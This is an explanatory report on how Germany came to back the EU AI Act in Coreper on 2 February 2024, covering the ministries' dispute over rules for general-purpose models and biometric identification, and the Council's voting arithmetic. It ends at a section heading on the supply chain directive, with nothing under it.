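# Germany's approval of the EU AI Act in February 2024

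## What was decided on 2 February 2024 and how Germany settles its vote

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. On 2 February 2024, representatives of all 27 member states confirmed its final text in Brussels. Germany's support had been in doubt until three days earlier, when Volker Wissing, the federal digital minister and a member of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP), indicated that Germany would back the deal. The FDP, which then governed with the Social Democrats and the Greens in the "traffic-light coalition", had pressed for less strict requirements, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. France hesitated even longer, and in *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*, Euronews reporter Cynthia Kroet described the outcome as uncertain until the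 very end.

The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. A note from the Council presidency, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), summarised it for the member states. The Act bans some uses, including emotion recognition at work and in schools, the untargeted collection of facial images for recognition databases and, with listed exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet technical and organisational requirements; European Newsroom, a joint service of European news agencies, gives law enforcement and employment as examples of high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the model behind ChatGPT, must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which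 the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

### From the political deal to the law

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, in which the national governments sit, agreed its negotiating position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament confirmed its own on 14 June 2023. The two then negotiated in trilogues, informal meetings where Parliament's negotiators and the member state holding the Council presidency try to agree on a text with the Commission's help. The fifth and last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and produced a deal on all political issues. Officials spent part of January 2024 aligning the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law,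 with the articles.

That deal did not yet commit any government. Germany had not taken part in the negotiations directly, because the presidency represents the member states in trilogues, as the federal government (Bundesregierung) told parliament in May 2024. The deal also differed from the Council's mandate on some points. For example, the Council had wanted a model to count as a systemic risk only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, but the deal set the threshold at 10^25. Governments had their first chance to accept or refuse the package as a whole in Coreper, the committee of the member states' permanent representatives to the EU, which prepares the ministers' decisions.

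The ambassadors' deputies cast the vote, although reports usually attribute it to the ambassadors. Coreper meets in two compositions, and the vote fell to the deputies' one, Coreper 1, because it handles telecommunications and the Council dealt with the AI Act as a telecommunications matter.

When the committee approved the AI Act on 2 February, it confirmed the text and authorised a letter to Parliament, as the presidency had asked (Council of the EU, *Summary Record*, 2024, item 17). The letter promised that the Council would approve the Act if Parliament adopted exactly this text at first reading, apart from corrections by the lawyer-linguists. Austria, Slovakia and the Commission attached statements. Germany did not, though it had attached one three days earlier to a regulation about human blood, tissue and cells.

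Parliament adopted the text on 13 March 2024. In the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Council's secretariat then noted that the result reflected the compromise and should therefore be acceptable to the Council. It proposed adoption as an "A" item, which ministers pass without debate. Coreper 1 cleared this on 15 May. The ministers for transport, telecommunications and energy adopted the Act on 21 May, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024) documents, and did so unanimously, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024). Only this vote legally completed the Council's part. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after its publication.

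Even then, most duties did not yet apply. Under the 2024 version, the bans applied after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after 12 and most other rules after 24. The Council of the EU (2026) was negotiating amendments to the Act in April 2026, so dates in texts from 2024 may no longer be correct.

Governments treated 2 February as the day of decision because after it they could no longer reopen the text without breaking the promise to Parliament. This fits Council practice. In his 2024 study *„The German Vote“ im Rat der Europäischen Union*, Andreas Wimmel, a political scientist at the University of Münster, describes an unwritten rule in Brussels that ministers vote formally only once a sufficient majority is certain. No draft failed in the qualified-majority votes he examined from 2010 to 2023, so any real contest takes place before the formal vote.

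A government can still change course between Coreper and the ministers' vote, because the commitment is political. In 2024, members of the Bundestag from the left-wing party Die Linke recalled that Germany had raised new demands over the EU's phase-out of combustion engines in March 2023, after the negotiations had closed. In their view, this was unprecedented and lost Germany goodwill. The risk of losing goodwill is a large part of why governments stand by a yes in Coreper.

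### Who speaks for Germany

No single German ministry is responsible for EU policy. Article 65 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, lets each minister run a department independently within the chancellor's guidelines and leaves some matters to the cabinet as a whole. The German branch of the European Movement (EBD 2025) lists this article and Article 23, on European integration, as the constitutional framework for German decisions on EU matters. For each EU law, a lead ministry drafts the German position and gets the other ministries concerned to agree on it.

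Two ministries shared the lead on the AI Act, as BMWK (2024) stated on the day of the vote: the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK) under Robert Habeck of the Greens, and the Federal Ministry of Justice (BMJ) under Marco Buschmann of the FDP. Wissing's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV) had to be consulted but did not lead. Outsiders could easily mistake it for a lead ministry because it represented Germany among the telecommunications ministers who would formally adopt the Act. In a 2023 Bundestag paper, the opposition CDU/CSU group counted the BMDV among the "lead ministries". When members of parliament asked about the arrangement, the federal government replied that the BMWK and the BMJ remained jointly in charge.

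A consulted ministry can nevertheless hold up the German vote. According to the economics ministry's (BMWi) *EU-Handbuch* (2020), a guide for federal officials, every item on Coreper's agenda needs an instruction from Berlin that the ministries concerned have agreed on. The economics ministry normally coordinates these instructions for Coreper 1. If the specialist units cannot agree, the dispute goes up to the directors-general. It can then go to the state secretaries for Europe, who meet about once a month, and finally to the cabinet, whose weekly agenda has a standing item on European questions.

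This procedure is based on section 74(6) of the ministries' joint rules of procedure, which requires the government to present a single position in EU bodies. The rule does not specify what happens when the government cannot agree on one. Wimmel explains that coalition agreements usually oblige the minister to abstain in that case. In May 2024, the government explained that it had abstained on the EU supply chain directive because its members had judged the compromise differently and its position had to be uniform. It gave the same explanation for its abstention on the rules for platform work.

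According to the handbook, a German representative who has no instruction cannot comment on the substance, and the chair may read the silence as consent. To be sure that Germany abstains, the ministries therefore have to agree at least on abstaining.

Die Linke asked whether Chancellor Olaf Scholz would use his power to set guidelines to resolve such deadlocks in future. The government did not say whether he would. It wrote that this power covers a framework, that the ministries fill in the details, and that each minister is responsible for coordinating Germany's position on EU laws in his or her field. The answer does not rule out a decision by the chancellery, but it implies that the ministries are normally expected to agree among themselves, which gives a minister who refuses to agree considerable influence.

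### Why an abstention works like a no

The Council decides most laws, including the AI Act, by qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states must vote in favour, which means 15 of 27, and together they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four states, so Germany cannot do it alone.

Both percentages are calculated from all member states, including those that abstain. A state that abstains is not counted in favour, but its population still counts in the total used for the 65% threshold, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The EU treaties do not state this explicitly for qualified-majority votes, but it follows from counting only the votes in favour. When the Council must decide unanimously, however, the treaties expressly allow a decision to pass despite abstentions.

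Germany's large population makes EU laws harder to pass when it abstains. Under the old system of fixed votes, it held 29 of 345, or 8.4%. The population rule, which took effect in November 2014 and has applied without exception since April 2017, nearly doubled that weight. Germany's share rose again after the United Kingdom left, reaching 18.72% by March 2024. When Germany abstains, a law's supporters have to make up the missing population with other states, often by offering them concessions.

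### The "German vote" in the figures

In Brussels, "German vote" has come to mean an abstention by Germany because its coalition partners cannot agree. The phrase is older than the traffic-light coalition. Wimmel traced it in the archive of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* to an interview from November 2005. Critics say that German governments abstain more often than others, and that they signal support during negotiations but back out shortly before the vote.

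Wimmel tested the first part. He collected every qualified-majority vote in the Council from 2010 to 2023, leaving out 115 votes that required unanimity. Germany took part in 1,358 of the qualified-majority votes and voted yes in 95.36%, against an average of 97.21% for all states. That puts it 24th of 28, counting the United Kingdom, which belonged to the EU for most of the period.

| Member state | Yes | No votes | Abstentions |
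|---|---|---|---|
| France | 99.78% | 1 | 2 |
| Italy | 98.67% | 11 | 7 |
| Belgium | 97.42% | 7 | 28 |
| Denmark | 97.17% | 26 | 9 |
| Germany | 95.36% | 28 | 35 |
| Austria | 94.55% | 31 | 43 |
| Poland | 94.40% | 41 | 35 |
| Hungary | 94.18% | 42 | 37 |
| United Kingdom | 82.38% | 56 | 111 |

These figures show that the slogan is not literally true. Austria and Hungary abstained more often than Germany, the United Kingdom far more often, and Poland exactly as often. Germany also abstained rarely, in about one vote in 39.

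Wimmel still considers Germany a special case because it abstained despite unusually good conditions for voting yes. Its voting weight gives the Commission a strong reason to accommodate it. All its governing parties were pro-European, its coalitions were mostly small, and it never had a minority government. Belgium abstained less often with coalitions of up to seven parties, and so did Denmark with minority governments throughout the period. The comparison is persuasive, but it does not explain why Germany abstains more often. Wimmel suspects that German coalition partners from opposite political camps disagree about how far the state should regulate, but he concedes that other countries with equally mixed coalitions abstain less.

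Germany's past votes by subject gave no clear indication of how it would vote on the AI Act. Germany never voted no or abstained on telecommunications, the field to which the Council assigned the Act. But the Act consists largely of common rules for products on the internal market, and Germany voted no or abstained in 11 of 111 internal market votes, more than twice its overall rate.

The data do not cover some of what Brussels complains about. They include abstentions but not the reasons for them, and abstentions can have causes other than coalition quarrels. For example, 33 of the British abstentions were in 2019, when the country was already leaving the EU. The totals also combine Angela Merkel's coalitions with the first two years of the traffic-light government, so they do not show whether the traffic-light government did worse. They end in December 2023, just before the votes on the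 AI Act and the supply chain directive.

The most serious gap in a vote count like Wimmel's concerns laws that never reach a formal vote. As Wimmel himself points out, if a German abstention leaves a draft without a majority, the presidency postpones it and the abstention does not appear in the statistics. The second part of the complaint, about late reversals, is equally hard to test with such a count. If a government threatens to abstain and then gives in, only its yes vote is recorded, so the German vote on the AI Act would look no different from the 1,295 before it.

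## What the ministries and the FDP disagreed about

Until late 2023, the German ministries had a common position on the AI Act. Germany voted for the Council's mandate in December 2022 and attached a statement asking for improvements. In August 2023, the government told parliament that the mandate and the statement together were still the basis of Germany's position in the trilogues (Bundesregierung, 2023).

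The Council adopted its mandate within a week of ChatGPT's release, and it gave little guidance on general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) records the CDU/CSU group's view that the Council largely left generative AI out of the Act and wanted the Commission to carry out an impact assessment and a consultation first. The European Parliament then wrote rules for generative AI into its position. In August 2023 the German government opposed classifying all generative AI as high-risk. It wanted proportionate duties that companies along the value chain could carry out and that would not discourage European developers, but it was still examining what those duties might be.

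### The paper with France and Italy

Germany settled on a position in November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, it circulated a joint paper with France and Italy on the 18th, and all three had already distanced themselves from the Spanish presidency's approach to foundation models. In the paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

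The compulsory part was small. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments' examples of its contents included the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted output. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. They could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during a set observation period without fixing the problem, and only after a further impact assessment.

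The three governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", which would set stricter rules for some foundation models than for others. They feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the large ones, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

Members of the Bundestag later asked which ministry had written the German part of the paper. Franziska Brantner, a Green politician and parliamentary state secretary in the BMWK, traced the paper to a meeting of the three economics ministers in Rome. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a head of department in the BMJ, insisted that it was the position of the whole government. If he was right, Habeck's and Wissing's ministries still agreed on foundation models three weeks before the final trilogue, and their later disagreement was about whether the December deal came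 close enough to that position.

### The hearing of 13 December 2023

The fullest record of the ministries' views is the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the verbatim minutes of a meeting of its digital committee five days after the deal. Brantner and Meyer-Cabri answered questions first. Wissing arrived later to report on his ministry's work, so he and Brantner never debated directly. All three said they did not yet have the complete written text.

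Brantner's preliminary verdict was positive, and she said that the ministry had feared worse in the preceding weeks. She named these gains:

- The Act regulates products and leaves out research and development.
- Companies that build on a general-purpose model get the information they need about it.
- Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new systems under supervision, are part of the law. Germany had pressed for these in particular.
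- Models without systemic risk fall under codes of practice and avoid excessive rules.
- Social scoring and emotion recognition at work are banned.

Not all of this was a German achievement. The research exemption was already under discussion in August 2023, when the government welcomed it. In *AI Act* (2024), Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, also claimed credit for the sandboxes. The codes of practice are the most likely to reflect German influence, because they resemble what Germany, France and Italy had proposed.

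Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU told the committee that most of the three-country paper seemed to be missing from the deal. Brantner disagreed, citing the starting positions of Parliament and the Council. Meyer-Cabri claimed only that the initiative had secured lighter rules for one group of models than Parliament had wanted. His claim is easier to defend, since the deal also contained the two tiers that the paper had opposed.

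Wissing was more guarded. He said that his ministry would support the process constructively but "not uncritically", and that he could not give a final assessment without the documents. He did not want to speculate, he said, because people would quickly accuse him of wanting to reject the compromise. When Brandl remarked that the digital minister had played no part in the negotiations, Wissing objected that he had represented Germany in the G7 and had personally proposed that its digital ministers draw up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, partly to prepare the ground for the AI Act.

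### Wissing's case against regulating the technology

At the hearing, Wissing started from the principle that the law should, as far as possible, regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same language model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. On this view, the law should regulate the ranking, which can harm someone, and not the model.

The BMWK accepted the principle, which was in the three-country paper, and Brantner herself praised the Act as product regulation. But she also pointed out that a small company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model may be liable for that product, and cannot develop it properly without information that only the model's developer has. Rules for uses therefore need at least some transparency from model developers.

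This is a good argument for the lower of the two tiers, where developers mainly have to provide information, but it does not justify the upper tier. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks whatever the models are used for, so the Act does regulate the technology in that tier. Brantner told the committee that Germany had never wanted to keep models out of the law and had only wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones. Her first claim is fair, because model cards would have been compulsory, but her second does not match the paper, in which the three governments proposed codes of conduct for all foundation models and rejected separate tiers.

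The boundary between the tiers depends mainly on how much computation is used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. When the FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser asked which existing models exceeded the threshold, Brantner said the ministry had heard that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini did.

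Computing power is a rough measure of risk. Parsa Marvi of the SPD noted at the hearing that developers were moving towards smaller models and asked whether the number of users would have been a better criterion. Brantner answered that other criteria, possibly including user numbers, could also count. She thought it was right not to fix a single figure permanently.

Wissing's second concern was the speed of change. He said that nobody could foresee how far rules for the technology itself would reach, and that AI might develop so quickly that Europe would soon have rules that no longer fitted. Brantner agreed that the technology was changing constantly, but thought the deal's flexibility answered this concern too. As she understood the procedure, the Commission could update the criteria for the upper tier through implementing acts, without another trilogue. Codes of practice would also be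 quicker to revise than legislation, and technical standards could replace them later.

Her answer deals with outdated thresholds better than with unforeseen effects, and it moves many decisions out of the law. Brantner acknowledged that much of the work now lay with the standards bodies, where companies, consumers and other groups from different countries have to reach a consensus, and that it was not yet clear who would check compliance. Developers may also find it harder to plan if the criteria can change quickly, and Germany, France and Italy had called legal certainty and predictability "of utmost importance" in their paper. The G7 code that Wissing preferred has the same weakness, however, since governments can revise it at least as easily. Both ministries wanted flexible codes but disagreed about how much binding law should back them.

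Wissing's main fear was that ill-suited rules would drive development out of Europe. He did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market in the world, and he argued that countries could control the security risks of AI only together. For both reasons he favoured the G7 code, which would apply similar expectations to developers everywhere. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) records a similar warning from Funke-Kaiser five weeks earlier. He opposed a motion by Die Linke to classify all foundation models as high-risk, which he thought would end their development in Europe. The SPD and the Greens also rejected the motion, so the coalition parties agreed that regulation should not go that far.

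Brantner replied that the Act leaves research and development free, creates sandboxes and puts only light duties on models without systemic risk. Barbara Benkstein of the far-right AfD asked how anyone could separate free research from regulated use when large technology companies do most of the research. Brantner referred to the definitions that officials were still refining and to case law on the same distinction in other fields. This answer was reasonable in legal terms, but a company could not have used it to determine at what point in developing a model its duties began.

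Neither side offered evidence on whether the rules would make developers leave. The two models that Brantner named support her case because both came from American companies, so the strictest duties did not appear to burden any European developer at the time. But Wissing was worried about the future, and a European company that caught up with its American rivals would cross the same threshold. The CDU/CSU put the American share of foundation models at 73% and the Chinese share at 15%, which left Europe at most 12%. These figures could mean that Europe had little to lose from strict rules, or that it had too few developers to risk discouraging them.

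The hearing suggests that the two ministries disagreed less about how to regulate AI than about whether the deal was good enough. When Benkstein quoted Wissing's earlier remark that a failure of the AI Act would be "less dramatic" than a bad law, Brantner said Wissing was "absolutely right" that the result had to be good. Meyer-Cabri added that Wissing had set the standard for the entire government. The BMWK thought the deal probably met that standard, while Wissing wanted proof from the text.

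### Facial recognition and civil liberties

Besides objecting to burdens on companies, the FDP wanted stricter rules on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Police can do this live, as people walk past a camera, or later, by searching recordings.

The 2021 coalition agreement supported that demand. AlgorithmWatch (2024), which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, quoted the agreement's commitment to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces through EU law in an open letter to the Bundestag. The agreement also rejected biometric capture "for surveillance purposes". The government read these passages narrowly. It wanted EU law to prohibit live identification but not retrospective identification, which it considered useful for evaluating evidence. Die Linke called this a breach of the coalition agreement.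 The government denied it and said any German use would still need a legal basis compatible with the constitution. As late as November 2023, the BMWK's Anna Christmann told the digital committee that the ministries were still discussing retrospective identification.

Germany did not get its full ban on live identification. Meyer-Cabri told the committee in December that the Council had no majority for one. Most member states disagreed, and France was particularly worried about losing the technology before the Olympic Games in Paris. The deal therefore prohibited live identification in principle but allowed a few exceptions for serious crimes. A judge had to approve each use, and police could search only for a specific person and had to show that the use, including its duration, was proportionate. Meyer-Cabri considered this very close to the German position.

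He said the ministry had heard that retrospective identification would also require a judge's approval. When the FDP's Maximilian Mordhorst asked whether governments with less regard for civil rights might find loopholes, Meyer-Cabri called this requirement an important safeguard.

In January 2024 Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament, said that this safeguard was missing. Hahn had been the liberal group's shadow rapporteur for the AI Act, meaning she negotiated the law on the group's behalf. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reported her objection that the text let police use retrospective facial recognition without court approval, and that this change was not in the December agreement. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), she called it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had let the text depart from the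 deal on crucial points.

The adopted Act partly supports her view. Article 26(10) requires approval for a targeted retrospective search for a suspect or a convicted person, but an administrative authority may grant it if its decision is binding and open to judicial review. Police need no approval when they first identify a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. These rules provide some control, but less than the safeguard the BMJ had described to the Bundestag.

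Germany could respond to this objection on its own, because the Act lets member states adopt stricter rules on biometric identification. AlgorithmWatch asked the Bundestag to ban it, and according to a 2024 Bundestag motion, several members from the SPD, the Greens and the FDP had publicly supported tighter national limits. At the December hearing, neither ministry would commit to stricter national rules. Germany had no such option for the rules on general-purpose models, since it could not exempt its own developers from them.

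### An FDP minister on each side

Marco Buschmann, whose BMJ had shared the lead on the Act for Germany, belonged to the FDP, as did Wissing, so the conflict was not simply between the FDP and the Greens. At the hearing, Buschmann's official defended both the rules for models and the compromise on biometrics, and Brantner called the cooperation between their two ministries excellent. In November, the FDP group had said in the Bundestag that the negotiations were going well for both business and civil rights.

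Hahn's record also differs from Wissing's. When two committees of the European Parliament adopted their position in May 2023, she praised its "clear liberal handwriting", according to the ALDE Party, the European liberal party of which she was vice-president. Parliament's position contained the direct rules for foundation models that Wissing opposed a few months later. Her main public complaint in January 2024 was about police powers. His objection and hers are both consistent with a liberal party that wants less regulation of companies and more limits on the state, but they called for different changes.

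By the time Parliament voted on 13 March 2024, Hahn had accepted the result. She listed its successes as the risk classification, the sandboxes and a definition of AI in line with the OECD's. She said she had wanted an "even more innovation-friendly" law, but it mattered that developers now had a legal framework.

How the individual FDP members voted is less clear. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which draws on Parliament's roll-call records, gives these totals:

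| | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members voting | 523 | 46 | 49 |
| Renew Europe, the FDP's group | 80 | 2 | 7 |
| Members from Germany | 61 | 5 | 19 |

The liberal group backed the Act by a wide margin, while Germans abstained far more often than Parliament as a whole. The FDP held only five seats, so the totals would fit either all its members voting in favour or all of them abstaining. Hahn's statement suggests acceptance but does not show how she or her colleagues voted.

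The CDU/CSU made both kinds of criticism. At the hearing in December, its member Thomas Jarzombek called the deal the "worst of both worlds" because it allowed an infrastructure for biometric surveillance and also burdened foundation models with bureaucracy. Mordhorst welcomed the first point as the clearest statement against biometric surveillance he had heard from the CDU/CSU. Brantner rejected the second, saying that foundation models faced only transparency duties, at first through codes of practice. This was true of the lower tier of models but omitted the duties for the upper tier.

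Jarzombek complained about bureaucracy but did not reject tiered rules as such. In the motion summarised in the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, his group had wanted documentation duties for foundation models to apply only to very large developers. On this point, the opposition had been closer to the eventual deal than the government was in its paper with France and Italy.

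### What Wissing's ministry still wanted in January 2024

No public report from January 2024 identifies an article that Wissing wanted to delete or a threshold he wanted to raise. Hahn made a specific objection to the biometric rules, but she spoke as a member of the European Parliament, not for the BMDV.

The government's own statement was equally general. The AfD had asked how the Act could become more business-friendly, referring to Wissing's warning against a "competition for the strictest regulation". In its answer, *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, which the BMWK sent on 22 January, the government promised to examine whether the result was innovation-friendly, fit for the future and balanced. It repeated that rules should apply where risks actually arise and said it would keep pressing for clear and workable provisions, but it named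 no amendment.

Wissing's arguments suggest that he would have preferred lighter duties for the most capable models, or none beyond a code of conduct. But that would have meant reopening the political deal, and according to the same answer, only its technical implementation remained. Eleven days before the Coreper vote, his ministry objected to the Act in general but had no publicly known demand that the other ministries could have met.

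## Why the government consented in the end

The German government went from open disagreement over the AI Act to approving it in less than three weeks. On 12 January 2024, Table.Media reported that it was unclear how Berlin would vote. Few people had read the law by then. KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, complained of weeks of uncertainty about what the December deal contained and was glad when the text, a four-column document of almost 900 pages, became public on 22 January. A day later, Table.Media found no consensus on it in the government or in the parliamentary groups.

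Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency from Spain at the new year, presented the final version to the member states at a technical meeting on 24 January. Luca Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv that most of them kept their reservations because they had not had time to analyse it. Thomas Mangin wrote in Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that France and Germany were also said to want to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI.

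German AI organisations then gave the law lukewarm support. On 26 January, the KI Bundesverband criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned that the Act's failure could do more damage than the law itself. The European elections in June and the formation of a new Commission would delay any second attempt, leaving ordinary companies uncertain for months about using AI products. A day later, appliedAI, a Munich initiative that helps companies adopt AI, called on the government to agree. appliedAI's *Stellungnahme zum EU AI Act* (2024) warned that a German abstention could set off a domino effect among other states, and that national laws would then split the single market.

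By 29 January the chancellery had intervened, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). The SPD and the Greens supported the deal, the FDP and especially Wissing's ministry resisted, and other countries were waiting for Germany. No public account describes what the chancellery did. On 30 January, Wissing announced that the dispute was over, and the economics and justice ministries announced that Germany would approve the Act. On 2 February all 27 member states approved the text. Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn, who handled the Act for the SPD in the Bundestag, wrote in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024) that they were "relieved" that the government now stood united behind it.

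### What the compromise consisted of

Wissing called the outcome a "workable compromise", and Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) attributed it to the governing parties in Berlin. That suggests a bargain within the coalition. But Wissing also said that the "negotiated compromise" laid the foundations for trustworthy AI, which describes the law better than an agreement on how to vote. He may have been accepting the December deal and calling it a compromise.

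According to the Reuters report *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024), Wissing said he had achieved improvements that would spare small and medium-sized businesses disproportionate requirements, but he gave no details. It is hard to find an improvement that dates from January. On the day of the vote, BMWK (2024) listed what Germany had achieved in the negotiations and mentioned smaller companies in connection with regulatory sandboxes and transparency from model developers. Brantner had already presented both to the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December, so if Wissing meant these, they were already part of the deal he had been resisting.

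Germany had little room to win further changes. According to Bertuzzi, the negotiators had locked the operative parts of the text, and governments could informally influence only the preamble. The Belgian presidency resisted significant changes because they could endanger the agreement with Parliament, and it presented the text to member states on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. A source also told Agence Europe that there were few last-minute changes.

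Germany's only specific request on record concerned medical devices. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, a spokesman for Wissing told Politico that the ministry wanted the Commission to make clear that the Act did not cover AI in such devices. Manufacturers already need approval for these devices under EU medical device law, and Wissing wanted to avoid double regulation.

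On the day of the vote, the European Commission responded to that concern, at least in part, in its *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024). It promised to set up an expert group of national authorities immediately after the Act's formal adoption. The group would advise on applying the Act alongside existing product safety law, such as the rules for medical devices, in vitro diagnostics and machinery.

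This was much less than the ministry had asked for. Wissing's spokesman wanted confirmation that the Act did not apply to medical devices, but the Commission offered advice on how to apply it to them. The Commission also based the group's task on an article already in the agreed text, so the statement changed no one's legal duties. The opportunity to advise was only partly new, because the Act already gave every member state a seat on a European Artificial Intelligence Board, which Euronews (2024) listed among the bodies planned in addition to the expert group. The clarification was also slow to come. In May 2025, draft guidance on medical devices was stalled, and Germany was among the critics who found it legally unclear, according to Bertuzzi (2025) for the news service MLex. The devices were still under the Act's high-risk rules after the political agreement to amend it in May 2026, according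 to the industry association MedTech Europe (2026).

The Commission's statement may have secured Germany's vote, but the evidence is indirect. On 5 February, Table.Media reported that the member states had given the Commission additional tasks and that Germany and France had specifically requested action on practical issues. A source told Agence Europe that the accompanying declaration allowed "some of us to have our wishes met". The statement's content and timing also fit this explanation. But Wissing announced his agreement three days before the Commission issued the statement, and no published document shows that he had made it a condition or had been promised it by then.

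Wissing's opposition in January led to no known change to any article of the Act. His ministry asked for a clarification, the Commission promised advice on the same subject, and the coalition said it would implement the Act in an innovation-friendly way. Table.Media judged on 30 January that he had been unable to prevail with his criticism, and nothing published since contradicts that.

### Whether Germany could have stopped the law

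Germany had a fairly strong bargaining position, even though it obtained so little. At least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population between them could have blocked the Act by voting against it or abstaining. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) gives the population shares for 2024 as 18.72% for Germany, 15.11% for France, 13.25% for Italy, 2.02% for Austria and 1.21% for Slovakia.

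Suppose that France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia had all withheld their consent while Germany voted yes. Their shares add up to

15.11 + 13.25 + 2.02 + 1.21 = 31.59%.

Without Germany, the opponents could not have blocked the law, because the other 23 states represented 68.41% of the population, more than the required 65%. If Germany had joined the opponents, the remaining 22 states would still have met the 15-state requirement, but the law would have failed because they represented only 49.69% of the population.

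| States withholding consent | Number | Population share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 18.72% | Passes |
| Germany, France | 2 | 33.83% | Passes |
| Germany, France, Italy | 3 | 47.08% | Passes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 4 | 31.59% | Passes |
| Germany, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 4 | 35.20% | Fails |
| Germany, France, Austria, Slovakia | 4 | 37.06% | Fails |
| All five | 5 | 50.31% | Fails |

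As the third row shows, Germany, France and Italy could not have stopped the law on their own, despite having almost half the EU's population. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains that the population criterion becomes irrelevant when fewer than four states are opposed. The three therefore needed a fourth state, but one of any size would have been enough, even Malta, with 0.12% of the population.

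Without Germany, the other four needed more than 3.41 additional percentage points to cross the 35% line. The Netherlands, Romania, Poland or Spain could each have made up the difference, as could two smaller states such as Czechia and Hungary. A blocking minority was therefore still mathematically possible after Germany's yes, but France had to find at least one more ally. An unnamed EU official had told Politico that the other states did not share the views of France, Germany and Italy. The law firm Pinsent Masons cited this remark in *Why EU lawmakers won’t allow the AI Act to fall*, which predicted a compromise.

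There was at least some effort to organise a blocking minority. The digital rights group EDRi accused both France and Germany of attempting it in *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024). Bertuzzi described only a French attempt to gather enough opposition to win concessions or even reject the deal. He thought Germany's decision tipped the balance decisively against France. In *Artificial intelligence*, Mangin likewise wrote that the threat of a block had "lessened considerably" on 30 January.

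However, the calculation shows only what would have happened if all these governments had acted on their doubts. Most member states had reservations in late January, but a reservation in a technical meeting is a way to keep a decision open. If only France had joined Germany in abstaining, the law would have passed comfortably. A German abstention would have made the law's defeat possible, and perhaps encouraged others to hold out, but it would not have guaranteed that defeat.

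### The other hesitant governments

France agreed on what Bertuzzi called "strict conditions". It wanted the Act's implementation to allow for competitive AI models, protect trade secrets and avoid overburdening companies with obligations for high-risk systems. It also wanted the EU to reassess the threshold for models with systemic risk. According to Agence Europe, France obtained regular updates of that threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, but the definition of these models stayed the same. The French economy ministry said its position had become favourable "because we have been heard".

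These gains were more specific than Wissing's, but still modest. Brantner had told the Bundestag in December that the Commission could update the criteria, and the leaked text that Pinsent Masons quoted before the vote already contained a recital on trade secrets. France's ministries were also divided, and a similar split in Berlin could have led Germany to abstain. The French culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the law enforcement exceptions, so both opposed the economy ministry's critical line.

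Italy had less at stake because it had no leading AI start-up to defend. It also held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic, and Bertuzzi wrote that the Italian government wanted to avoid drama despite its discontent.

Austria's and Slovakia's objections had little to do with the burden on model developers. In its *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024), Austria said the compromise had not fully removed its concerns about data protection and consumer rights. It repeated these concerns when ministers adopted the Act in May, and questioned whether a law regulating a market should also set the limits of police practices (Council of the EU, 2024). In its *SK Statement on the AI Act* (2024), Slovakia asked the Commission to clarify the definition of an AI system in line with international work, and insisted that member states could still regulate people's private use of AI.

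The five governments could have stopped the law together, but they had no common demand. France wanted lighter duties for companies, while Austria's objections concerned the protection of citizens. A concession to one might not have addressed the other's concerns, which made it easier for the presidency to refuse changes.

### Why Germany abstained on the supply chain directive

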